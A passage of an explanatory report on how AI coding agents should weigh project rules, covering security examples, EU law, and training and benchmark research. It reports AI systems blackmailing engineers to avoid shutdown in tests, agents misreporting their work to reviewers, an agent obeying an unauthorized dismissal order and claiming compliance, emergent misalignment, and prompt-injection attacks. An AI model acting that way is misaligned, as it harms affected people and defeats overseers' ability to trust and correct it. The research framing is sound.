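|---|---|---|
| No comments | Follow silently | Only the team has to read the code |
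| No `try/except` in service code | Follow silently | The installer sets up a supervisor |
| No tests for prototypes | Follow and mention | The team bears the risk and can add tests later |
| MD5 for cache keys | Follow silently | No protection depends on these keys |
| Build SQL by joining strings | Narrowest reading, flagged | User input could change the query |
| Certificate checks off in all clients | Decline that part | Customers bear the risk, and a narrower exception would do |
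| Full card numbers in logs | Decline that part | Cardholders bear the risk, and the last four digits would do |
| No mention of known vulnerabilities in change descriptions | Ask first | Nothing in the project shows how customers would find out |

The rule against comments has a small downside, as OpenSSL's unexplained calls showed. If the agent has to write code that looks like a mistake, it can explain why in the commit message. The rule also doesn't require anyone to delete existing comments.

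SQL is the language in which programs query databases. The team probably wants plain SQL instead of a library that generates it, and the agent can respect that without putting user input into the query text:

```python
# Literal reading of the rule
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Narrowest reading: join the query text, pass the value separately
db.execute("SELECT " + columns + " FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
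```

If somebody types `' OR '1'='1` as an email address, the condition in the first query becomes `email = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is always true, so the program returns every customer's orders. In the second query, the database treats the whole input as an email address. Joining `columns` into the query is safe as long as its value comes from a fixed list in the code.

The team presumably wants card numbers in the logs so that support staff can find a failed payment. A payment ID and the last four digits are enough for that. If the logs contain full card numbers, anyone who can read the logs or a backup could steal the numbers, and the cardholders would never know where the thief got them.

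Two verdicts change if one fact about the project changes.

MD5 turns any input into a 128-bit fingerprint. Security advice warns against it because attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. If nobody is trying to cause a match, the probability that any two of *n* fingerprints match is about *n²* / 2^129. For a billion cache entries that is roughly 1.5 × 10^−21, so MD5 works well for a cache of a shop's own product pages. Replacing it would only invalidate the existing entries and force the cache to refill.

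Now suppose the cache holds virus-scan results for files that suppliers upload. An attacker prepares a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 fingerprint and uploads the harmless one first. The scanner passes it, and the program stores "clean" under that fingerprint. When the malicious file arrives, the program finds the stored result and skips the scan. The rule's wording still covers this cache, but the agent should use a stronger function such as SHA-256 and tell the developer.

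For the rule about vulnerabilities, suppose the project's security policy commits the company to publishing an advisory two weeks after each security update. The agent then no longer needs to ask, and it should leave the flaw out of the public description, because customers will hear about it once they have had time to update. It could truthfully write "Fix length handling in file import" without drawing attention to the flaw. If the rule instead required the agent to call the fix a performance improvement, the agent should decline, because that would be false and people rely on the description.

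An agent that can't ask should also leave the flaw out of the public text and report it privately to the developer, because publication can't be undone and the developer can still disclose the flaw later.

### How much should the agent decide?

These verdicts leave a fair amount to the agent's judgment, and some people would leave it much less. One view is that the assistant is a tool and the owner of the code decides. Compilers translate insecure code, and programmers would hate one that didn't. OpenAI defends its chain of command partly on these grounds, arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

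There is also a safety argument for obedience. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some acquaintances prefer models that just obey orders, because they worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good.

Both arguments weigh against an agent that secretly overrides its instructions. They are weaker against one that leaves certificate checks on and says so, because the developer keeps full control and can remove the check in seconds. The comparison with a compiler is also imperfect, because an agent may write lines that nobody reads, whereas a compiler translates only what the programmer wrote. But the tool view is right about most of the file. The owner's preference should be enough to justify the first four rules in the example as the project stands, and an agent that argued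 about them would be a nuisance.

A different view is that an assistant doing a professional's work owes the public what a professional would. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for people who work in computing, requires members to follow their organization's policies unless there is a compelling ethical justification not to (ACM, 2018). A rule may be unethical if it "causes recognizable harm", and members should consider challenging it through existing channels before they break it. Anyone who breaks a rule must accept responsibility for doing so.

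The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also share an older code for software engineers, printed in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* in Communications of the ACM. It puts the public interest first and has clauses that match several of the six questions. Under this code, engineers should make sure the employer and the client understand and accept significant trade-offs. When a document needs approval, they should rely on it only if an authorized person has approved it. They should also disclose dangers to the appropriate people. IEEE, the Computer Society's parent organization, likewise expects its members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

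These codes don't favour adding protection everywhere. The software engineering code allows departures from professional standards that are "ethically or technically justified", which easily covers Google's ban on exceptions. The ACM's own code has stricter wording: members should follow accepted best practice unless they have a compelling *ethical* reason not to, and Google's reasons are practical. But the ACM also tells members to discourage security precautions that are "situationally inappropriate", and warns that misguided reports of risks can do harm.

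The professional codes are a good guide to what an agent should disclose, but a weaker guide to what it should do next. An engineer whose employer ignores a serious danger may have to report it to the authorities, but the engineer can spend weeks checking the facts and is personally accountable for a false alarm. A coding agent may have seen only a tenth of the system, and the developer is accountable for what the agent does. The agent therefore has a duty to warn the person running it, but not necessarily a duty to report the danger to a higher authority.

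The third position is that an agent should perhaps mostly ask when it doesn't know the company's network, contracts or plans. The benchmark results on needless precautions lend this some support, since agents hardly changed their behavior when somebody else already handled a risk. An agent that misjudges whether a risk is already handled could also misjudge whether a rule is harmful.

But many of the missing facts are in the repository. Asking a developer whether a supervisor exists wastes time if the agent can open the deployment file. Questions, like routine warnings, also become less useful when there are too many. In the example, only the vulnerability rule needs a question at the start, because the agent can't learn from the code how the company informs its customers.

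### What the law doesn't let a team waive

A team can give up a protection that exists for its own benefit, but not one the law requires. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, covers hardware and software products on the EU market, including products like the stock-keeping software. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

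The official text on EUR-Lex sets out the main product requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027. Based on a risk assessment and where applicable, products must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market
- come with secure default settings
- protect data, for example by encrypting it in storage and in transit
- process only the data they need for their purpose

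Products already on the market by that date have to meet these requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

Three of the company's rules are hard to reconcile with this list. Turning off certificate checks everywhere exposes data in transit. Logging full card numbers keeps data the software doesn't need. Once the team knows that joined SQL strings let attackers read other customers' orders, it is selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability.

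The Act treats the rule on change descriptions more leniently. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw, including its severity and how users can fix it. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. The two-week policy in the example fits that exception, but a policy of never publishing the information doesn't. The Act doesn't require the information to be in the change description, so an advisory is enough.

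A separate duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

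This duty covers older products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, so companies don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws. An ordinary bug that an agent finds while editing code therefore doesn't start the 24-hour clock, but evidence that somebody is using the bug to break in may well start it once the company becomes aware of that evidence. An agent that finds such evidence at night should use whatever urgent channel the company has given it, because waiting to mention it in a pull request the next morning could use up a third of the time.

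A company that breaks the main requirements or the reporting duty can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €25 million. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the organizations that look after open-source projects are exempt from all the Act's fines.

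The law still lets a manufacturer decide that a particular requirement doesn't apply to its product, but the manufacturer must clearly justify this in the technical documentation, much as a MISRA project must justify deviating from a required guideline. A line in AGENTS.md is unlikely to be enough. The agent can't settle the legal question either, since it may not know where the company sells the product or what is in its risk assessment. For the logging rule, the agent could write: "I logged the last four digits instead of the full card number. Full numbers in logs may break data-protection and card-industry rules, so please check with whoever handles compliance before changing this."

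## Training the judgment

A developer can put the six questions into a prompt, but how well the model weighs the answers depends on its training. The best-known training on conflicting instructions teaches models the simpler task of ranking instructions by their source.

### Ranking instructions by source

The instruction hierarchy began at OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the application developer's instructions, so an email assistant might obey a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to the sender. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example.

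"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how a model was trained to rank instructions by their source. For compatible instructions, the training examples split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Its resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. It also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

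Wallace and colleagues' rule was to ignore every instruction found while browsing or using a tool, and they described it as something to refine later. The rule is sensible for web pages, but a coding agent that applied it strictly would ignore a conventions file it had opened itself in a subfolder.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) published a larger training set for the same purpose. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a slot for a lower-ranking message. A second model without safety guardrails writes that message, testing drafts on the current version of the model in training and revising them based on which ones work. A short Python program then grades the answer. Apart from the conflict, the tasks are easy,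 so a failure nearly always means the model mishandled the ranking.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid attackers, who could refine their messages over many attempts, broke 11.7% of the tasks, compared with 36.2% before. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

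A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where refusing counts as failure, such as one whose instructions give a password and state that it isn't confidential. When they left out the added tasks, the safety score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Two rules with the same rank

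Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with every possible response and works down from the highest-ranking instruction, each time keeping only the responses that satisfy the next one. If an instruction would leave no responses at all, the model ignores it. With *B* for the responses still allowed and *C* for those that satisfy the next instruction, the rule is:

*B becomes B ∩ C if the two have any response in common; otherwise B stays the same.*

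If the system message contains nothing about error handling, *B* includes code with and without `try/except`. The conventions file arrives in a user message, and its crash rule limits *B* to code without `try/except`. The procedure doesn't check whether a supervisor exists, so teams get the same code whether or not they have one.

Moving the safety default to a higher rank doesn't help, because the model would then ignore the crash rule for both teams.

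A finer ranking has the same limit. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe. But a harmful rule and a harmless one in the same AGENTS.md have the same level and weight. Models still need the ranking so they don't obey instructions in a web page, though it only determines who may instruct the agent, not whether the reason for an instruction applies in the project.

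### Training on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has evidence that explanations can teach a model more than correct actions alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and measure how often the model uses it.

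| Training material | Misbehavior before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases close to the test, where the assistant behaves well | 22% | 15% |
| Similar cases, where the assistant also explains its ethical reasoning | 22% | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

The first three rows average three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last covers blackmail only.

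All of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts in the first row showed an assistant turning down an offer much like the ones in the test, yet the training had little effect. For the second row, the researchers generated the answers with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and rejecting deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers included both the choice and an explanation of it.

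In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only helps think it through, so these conversations look quite unlike the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on a set of near-test cases 28 times as large, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

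The documents and stories had nothing to do with blackmail either. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on patterns from text about AIs, much of it science fiction, and that training on better stories improves those patterns. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on cases close to the test carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A model can probably learn to recognize a scene and behave well in it without learning much about why. Its good test score is then a misleading guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

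The same could happen with house rules. A transcript in which an agent leaves out `try/except` shows only the action. If the agent adds that it found the restart setting in the deployment file, the transcript also shows what the action depends on. The equivalent of the advice conversations would be a conversation in which a developer asks whether to put a crash rule in the conventions file and the model explains when the rule would be safe.

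It is unclear whether such lessons would spread to other rules. Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for one of the same methods. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs.

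These findings are compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data, mostly on two of Anthropic's smaller models, and say they don't fully understand why the documents work. They showed that good behavior can carry over to very different situations, but not that it usually does. A developer who trains an agent on error handling in Python shouldn't expect it to have learned anything about buffer checks in C.

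### Insecure code with a stated purpose

An agent that follows a project's unusual rules will sometimes write code without a usual protection. Rewarding that in training might change the agent's other behavior as well as its code.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function also lets every account on the machine change the copy.

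As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and in models from several companies.

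In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Because the answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. They suggest that the model learns from the perceived intent behind the answers, which looks malicious when an assistant slips flaws into a stranger's program but helpful when it prepares examples for a security course.

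A later experiment weakened this result. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on the same teaching examples, again gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions. But when wording about preparing materials for a class was added, the rate rose to 7.1%, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. The stated purpose had not removed all of the misbehavior in GPT-4.1, and what remained was tied to wording that resembled the training examples.

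Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a related method, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that this instruction almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets. But Dubiński and colleagues could bring the misbehavior back with quite innocent system prompts, including one that asked for a truth-seeking AI.

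The teaching experiment suggests that training examples should include the reason for a project's conventions. An agent trained to leave out checks without being shown why could learn to be careless. If the example includes a restart setting, the agent can see a legitimate reason for leaving out the checks.

The experiment doesn't show that this would work. Letting a supervised process crash isn't insecure, so training on it may have no side effects to prevent. The teaching purpose also changed only how the model behaved elsewhere, and the code it wrote had the same flaws. Most importantly, the model had nothing to check the stated purpose against. An agent trained on such data could learn that any stated reason makes unsafe code acceptable, and the Bochum files gave a false but respectable-sounding reason.

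### A proposal: matched pairs

Developers could instead train agents on matched pairs of projects. The two projects in a pair have the same task and the same house rule but differ in one fact that changes the right response. None of the studies discussed here trained a model this way. *ParanoiaEval* uses similar pairs to test agents, though without conventions files, and Sun and colleagues have called for training on tasks with vulnerable existing code.

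| Rule in both projects | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 for cache keys | The cache holds thumbnails of the shop's own photos. Use MD5. | It holds virus-scan results for suppliers' files. Use SHA-256 and say so. |
| Let services crash | systemd restarts the service. Follow silently. | Nothing restarts it, and a person reviews every change. Follow, and report the missing setting. |
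| No length checks in `core/` | Every caller checks first. Add nothing. | The import command doesn't. Add a check there and say so. |
| Use `print` for messages | The rule is a week old and the logging code is older. Use `print`. | The rule is two years old and every later module uses logging. Use logging and mention the conflict. |

In the crash-rule pair, the agent writes the same code in both projects and only its message differs. In the other pairs, the code differs too.

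Each rule in the conventions file should appear in four equally common versions, with or without a stated reason and with or without the fact that justifies the rule, so the stated reason is sometimes false. An agent is right in only half of these versions if it always follows the rule, always keeps its safety default, or follows the rule whenever the file gives a reason. To do better, it has to look for the fact, and the reward could teach it how much effort to spend looking.

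The file's tone should also vary without changing the right answer, so that the agent doesn't judge a rule by its tone, as DeepSeek did with the Bochum files.

The reward would have four parts, which work like this for the MD5 pair:

- **Working code.** The project's tests pass, and a second request for the same file comes from the cache.
- **Exploit tests.** In the virus-scan project, the grader tries the attack with two files that share an MD5 fingerprint, and the program has to scan the second one.
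- **Harmless rules.** In the thumbnail project, the keys have to use MD5. In both projects, the code follows the team's rules on naming and layout.
- **Accurate disclosure.** In the virus-scan project, the final message explains the change to SHA-256. In the thumbnail project, a warning about MD5 lowers the reward.

A program can check the first three parts. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that a program couldn't grade objectively, and judging whether a house rule is harmful would normally be such a task. Here, the person who built the pair already knows whether the rule is harmful, because they changed the fact that determines it. Grading the disclosure probably requires a language model to read the message, but that model can be given the answer too.

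If an exploit works, the agent should get no reward. Otherwise it could make up for an insecure program with a well-written warning.

Developers could first fine-tune the model on worked examples in which the agent explains its decision, since explanations made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments. They would then use reinforcement learning on the pairs.

Building the pairs would take a lot of work. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples with little work by taking two text-processing instructions and running a small program for each. A software project has many more parts, and an accidental second difference within a pair could reveal the answer or make it wrong. Someone would have to check all the pairs, or at least a good sample, by hand.

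### How the training could go wrong

An agent could learn to write plausible excuses. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents sometimes write accounts of their work that convince reviewers they achieved something they didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Rewarding convincing messages would make the problem worse. The grader should instead check each factual claim against the project. For example, if the agent writes that systemd restarts the service, the grader should confirm that the restart setting exists.

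Training on these pairs is also likely to make the agent warn constantly. In a set of 1,000 pairs, about 1,000 of the 2,000 tasks need a warning about the rule, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The agent could learn that frequency along with the judgment. Adding 18,000 ordinary tasks that need no warning would bring the share down to 5%, and training should penalize any warning on those tasks.

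Refusal is the easiest way to pass an exploit test, because an agent that writes nothing can't write a vulnerability. Requiring working code rules out a complete refusal, but an agent could still decline only the disputed rule every time. In the first project of each pair, the rule is harmless, so declining it loses reward. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out projects like these would produce an agent that looks slightly safer and is much less useful.

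Faulty exploit tests could do the most damage. If a test misses a flaw, training rewards the agent for handing over insecure code without mentioning the flaw, the kind of example that caused emergent misalignment. A small share of such examples may be enough. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 5% insecure code with ordinary conversations, and the resulting models still gave harmful answers when asked for a Python string. The result may not carry over, because they fine-tuned on fixed answers instead of using rewards, but it is still a good reason for people to read a sample of the code that earned full marks.

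Finally, the agent might learn where the answers usually are. If the deciding fact is always in a folder called `deploy/`, the agent will open that folder and look no further. In another project, the restart setting could be in a cloud provider's configuration, a start-up script or a different repository. Varying the location during training should help, but developers can only tell whether the agent has learned to search by testing it on projects that keep the fact somewhere not used in training.

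## Testing the judgment

A developer who has trained an agent on matched pairs needs to check whether its judgment has improved. Most existing tests of conventions files measure how often agents obey rules or how often they finish a task. An agent can do well on both without being able to tell a harmless rule from a harmful one.

### What existing tests measure

An agent that complies with a rule might have done the same thing without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases from ones where the rule made the difference. They gave agents 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the system prompt, the project's conventions file, the user's messages and the descriptions of tools and skills. They also ran tasks with a rule withheld, to see what models do by default. Twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied.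 They followed between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against their defaults, and every model did worse on these than overall. A convention peculiar to one project usually goes against a model's defaults, so a general score for following instructions will tend to overstate how well an agent follows it.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models pairs of contradictory rules, with each rule in a different place. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages tied for the highest precedence, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The tie is a little surprising because OpenAI's chain of command puts system messages above user messages. But the experiment covered only four pairs of rules, and the models came from several companies.

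The main scores are also rough. A language model was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers used a different judge on a sample of 116, the two judges' verdicts matched in only 62.1% of cases.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by having programs do all the grading. Its 65 tasks are office work, not programming. In each, the agent works at a fictional company with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and gets a request such as dealing with the day's email. The programs check 824 conditions, 232 of which require that the agent did *not* do something forbidden. A run passes only if it meets every condition for its task. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of its runs. Newer models do better, with three tied at 52.3% on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark results page.

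In one benchmark scenario, the handbook allows only two named people to authorize a dismissal, but a vice-president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead anyway. In nearly every failed run across the benchmark, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook.

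This is a good test of whether an agent checks who has authority over a rule. But the programs grade agents against the handbook and its authorized updates, so an agent that refused to follow a harmful policy would fail.

Other studies measure whether conventions files help agents finish their work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and increased costs by up to 19%. Files generated by agents lowered the success rate by about 2 points and increased costs by 23%. Chance could explain both changes in the success rate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness, though its experiment could have missed a gain as large as 10 to 15 points.

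Despite these results, agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' runs did respond to the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. That difference matters to a team that has standardized on `uv`, even though the tests pass either way.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of rule help coding assistants. They ran Claude Code on 58 bugs that it fixed only some of the time. It fixed 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. In another experiment, they removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. The three rules whose removal clearly hurt performance were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". The four whose removal helped were positive instructions, including "follow code style" and "handle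 edge cases". They therefore advise developers to write prohibitions.

The evidence for that advice is thin. Every comparison in the first experiment used the same single set of runs without rules. The researchers measured that baseline again and got an average of 60.3% across three sets, which would leave little of the gain. Only one of the 18 rules had a statistically significant effect, and it would not remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. The advice also doesn't help with safety. "No try/except in service code" is a prohibition, and whether it does harm depends on the supervisor.

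### Two rates instead of one

A test of obedience counts a justified refusal as a failure. A pure security test doesn't penalize needless disobedience, so an agent that overrode every unusual rule would do well on it, even though no team would want to use that agent.

Scoring harmless and harmful rules separately avoids both faults. Let *B* be the share of harmless unusual rules that the agent follows, and *H* the share of harmful rules that it follows. A good agent has a high *B* and a low *H*. The simplest combined score is the difference, *B − H*. A second one comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how willing they are to report it:

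*d′ = z(B) − z(H)*

Here *z* of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

In the model behind the formula, the agent gives each rule a rough rating for how acceptable it looks and follows those rated above some threshold. The ratings of harmless and harmful rules form two overlapping bell curves, and *d′* is the distance between their centres. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart has a *d′* of 0.

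Here are three invented agents. The last two columns show what each would score on an obedience test with equal numbers of harmless and harmful rules, and on a security test that counts only the harmful rules it declined.

| | *B* | *H* | *B − H* | *d′* | Obedience test | Security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.36 | 92.5% | 10% |
| Agent 2 | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 2.56 | 50% | 90% |
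| Agent 3 | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 1.39 | 22.5% | 95% |

Agent 2 has by far the best judgment but ranks first on neither of the usual tests. Agent 1, which follows nearly every rule, scores highest on the obedience test, and the highest score on the security test goes to Agent 3, which overrides most harmless rules.

Suppose a developer adds a general warning to Agent 2's prompt, and the agent raises its threshold by one standard deviation. *H* falls from 10% to about 1%, so the security test score rises from 90% to 99%. But *B* falls from 90% to 61%, and the team has to remove unwanted code after about four tasks in ten. *d′* is still 2.56 because the agent is more cautious but no better at telling the rules apart. The general warnings in the ETH study of copied vulnerabilities may have had a similar effect.

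Anyone publishing *d′* should publish *B* and *H* as well. The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true, and it treats both kinds of error alike, although following a harmful rule can do far more harm than overriding a harmless one. The formula also fails if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of runs in which the assistant followed the rule and 1 to the total number of runs.

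### A test built from matched pairs

The matched pairs proposed earlier for training would work equally well as a test. The test needs new projects, including some with kinds of rules that the training left out. In most pairs, the changed fact should also change the code the agent should write, because *B* and *H* depend on what the code does. Pairs like the one for the crash rule, where only the message should differ, count toward the disclosure score instead.

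The agent should also work on each project once without the rule. If it uses MD5 for the thumbnail cache anyway, then using MD5 when the rule requires it doesn't show that the rule influenced its choice. Huang and colleagues took the same precaution.

The harmless rules should resemble real ones, so that an agent can't assume every odd line is a trap. Zarzycki found that rules in popular projects most often concern code conventions, building and the agent's workflow, and that about half the projects have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Every test file should include a few rules like these next to the rule under test.

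Three things should vary from pair to pair:

- **The reason.** The file gives a true reason, a false one, a vague one such as "for performance", or none.
- **The provenance.** The edit history shows that the lead engineer added the rule last week, that someone who has since left added it two years ago, or that an agent did.
- **The stakes.** A mistake costs the team an hour, or exposes customers' data.

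Testing every combination in every project would require 24 versions of each project, so it is more practical to spread the combinations evenly over the pairs. The results should then show *B* and *H* separately for each value. If an agent's *H* is low when the file gives no reason but high when it gives a false one, the agent is trusting whatever the file claims.

To grade a run, the tester first runs functional tests that the agent can't read, then exploit tests. If the code doesn't work, the run shouldn't count toward *B* or *H*, since an agent that writes nothing hasn't shown any judgment. The tester should report the share of these failed runs separately for harmless and harmful rules. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by abandoning every task that has a rule it might get wrong.

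Disclosure is measured separately, by how often the final message gives an accurate warning when one is needed and how often it warns when none is needed. As in training, the grader has to check the message against the project.

The test is only as good as its labels. The person who built a pair knows which fact they changed, but may be wrong about whether it changes the right answer. At least two experienced engineers should label each project independently, before anyone runs an agent on it. Raw agreement can be misleading, since two people guessing between two equally common labels would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

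*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If the engineers agree on 90% of projects and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which researchers generally consider strong. Projects they disagree on should stay out of *B* and *H*. Those projects could form a separate set for testing whether the agent asks a question, which is often the right response when experts disagree.

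### How many runs are enough

To compare two agents' rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of independent runs that each agent needs is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one agent follows 45% of harmless rules and the other 55%, each agent needs about 390 runs. Rates closer to 0% or 100% require fewer runs, about 200 per agent for 80% against 90%. These run counts apply separately to *B* and *H*. Detecting a ten-point difference in *B − H* takes about twice as many runs, because the comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

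Repeated runs of one task are correlated, so they add less information than runs on new projects. If an agent runs *m* times on each project and the correlation between those runs is *r*, the total number of runs has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five runs per project and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 390 runs become about 1,170 across 234 projects. Adding projects is therefore more efficient than repeating them, but some repetition is still necessary because a single run, as in the Bochum study, can't show whether an agent follows a given rule always or half the time.

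A test with 240 pairs of projects and five runs of each project would take 2,400 runs per agent, plus the runs without the rule. Zhang and colleagues paid about $2,000 for just over 5,000 runs, so 2,400 runs would cost roughly $1,000 at the same rate. Having experts build and label the 240 pairs would cost far more.

Few existing experiments are close to this size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with 58 tasks they could detect only differences of about 15 points or more, even though each condition used the same tasks.

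### A rules file compared with a gate

Some developers would rather put important rules into software that an agent can't override than depend on the agent's judgment. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two approaches, using a 278-word file of ordinary security and reliability rules.

Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on up to 20 small web projects with the file, with no file, and with a neutral file of similar length. Three of the agents also faced four temptations. In one, the permitted web address rejected a request, and using a forbidden address would have completed the job. A *gate* between the agent and a mock web service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

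The agents made forbidden requests in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

For the three temptations that involved web requests, Dhuri had planned to test agents with the rules file and agents with no file, both with and without the gate. A mistake in the run script left the gate on in all of these runs, so it is unknown how often the rules file alone would have stopped an agent. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and the forbidden requests got through in 7 of those 45 runs.

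The samples were also small, with 15 runs per condition for each temptation, so zero violations is still compatible with a true rate of about 20%. One result suggests that the file influenced behavior. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the file, but with the file it tried to use one in only one run of five, and the gate blocked the attempt.

The gate has a perfect record because it is designed to refuse every request on its list. The experiment therefore adds little to the argument for gates. That argument is still sound, because a gate, like a hook in Claude Code, works regardless of what the model does. Panavas and colleagues also recommend enforcing the most important policies outside the model.

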